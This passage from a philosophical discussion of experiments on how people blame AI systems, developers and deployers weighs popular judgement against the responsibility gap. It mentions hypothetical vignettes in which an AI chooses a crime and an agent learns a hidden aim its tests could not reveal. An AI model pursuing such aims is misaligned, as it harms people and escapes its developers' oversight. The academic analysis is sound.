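Hidalgo and colleagues say that their book is about how people judge machines, not how they should. The two questions are easy to confuse. Carro and Lagnado write that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants still held the developer responsible when the AI had chosen the crime. But Matthias's claim was about whether anybody deserves the blame, and the developer in these stories clearly deserved some, because it had ignored its tests or done too few. A better test would be a story about a careful developer whose agent had learned an aim that no reasonable test could have revealed.

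Still, popular judgements may have some authority. Stuart and Kneer argue that blame is a social phenomenon, so if enough people blame machines, the practice will eventually gain moral and legal significance even if it began as a mistake. Carro and Lagnado point out that courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm. And anyone who bases an account of responsibility on how people hold one another responsible, as Strawson and Gogoshin do, can't easily dismiss a settled practice of blaming machines.

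The way people assign blame doesn't seem settled. A few words about a machine's ability to plan changed how wrong its accidents seemed, and a description of its components lowered the user's blame by more than 20 points. Zhang and colleagues warn that a marketing team could use such effects to steer public opinion. If popular judgement decided who was to blame, a developer could make its product less blameworthy by describing it differently.

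However, it may be reasonable to take a machine's accident more seriously than a human's. A self-driving car that swerves to avoid a falling tree and hits a pedestrian may have a fault that every copy shares, whereas a human driver who does the same may never do it again. Some participants who called a machine's action wrong may also have meant only that the machine was defective.

The third juror's answers are harder to defend, because the deployer's share fell from 40% to 30% even though the story hadn't changed and there was one fewer party to share the fault. Unless the juror had reconsidered the evidence, at least one of those figures is wrong. An experiment can expose this kind of inconsistency without assuming any theory of blame, but it can't show which figure to keep. That depends on what the deployer could have known and prevented.
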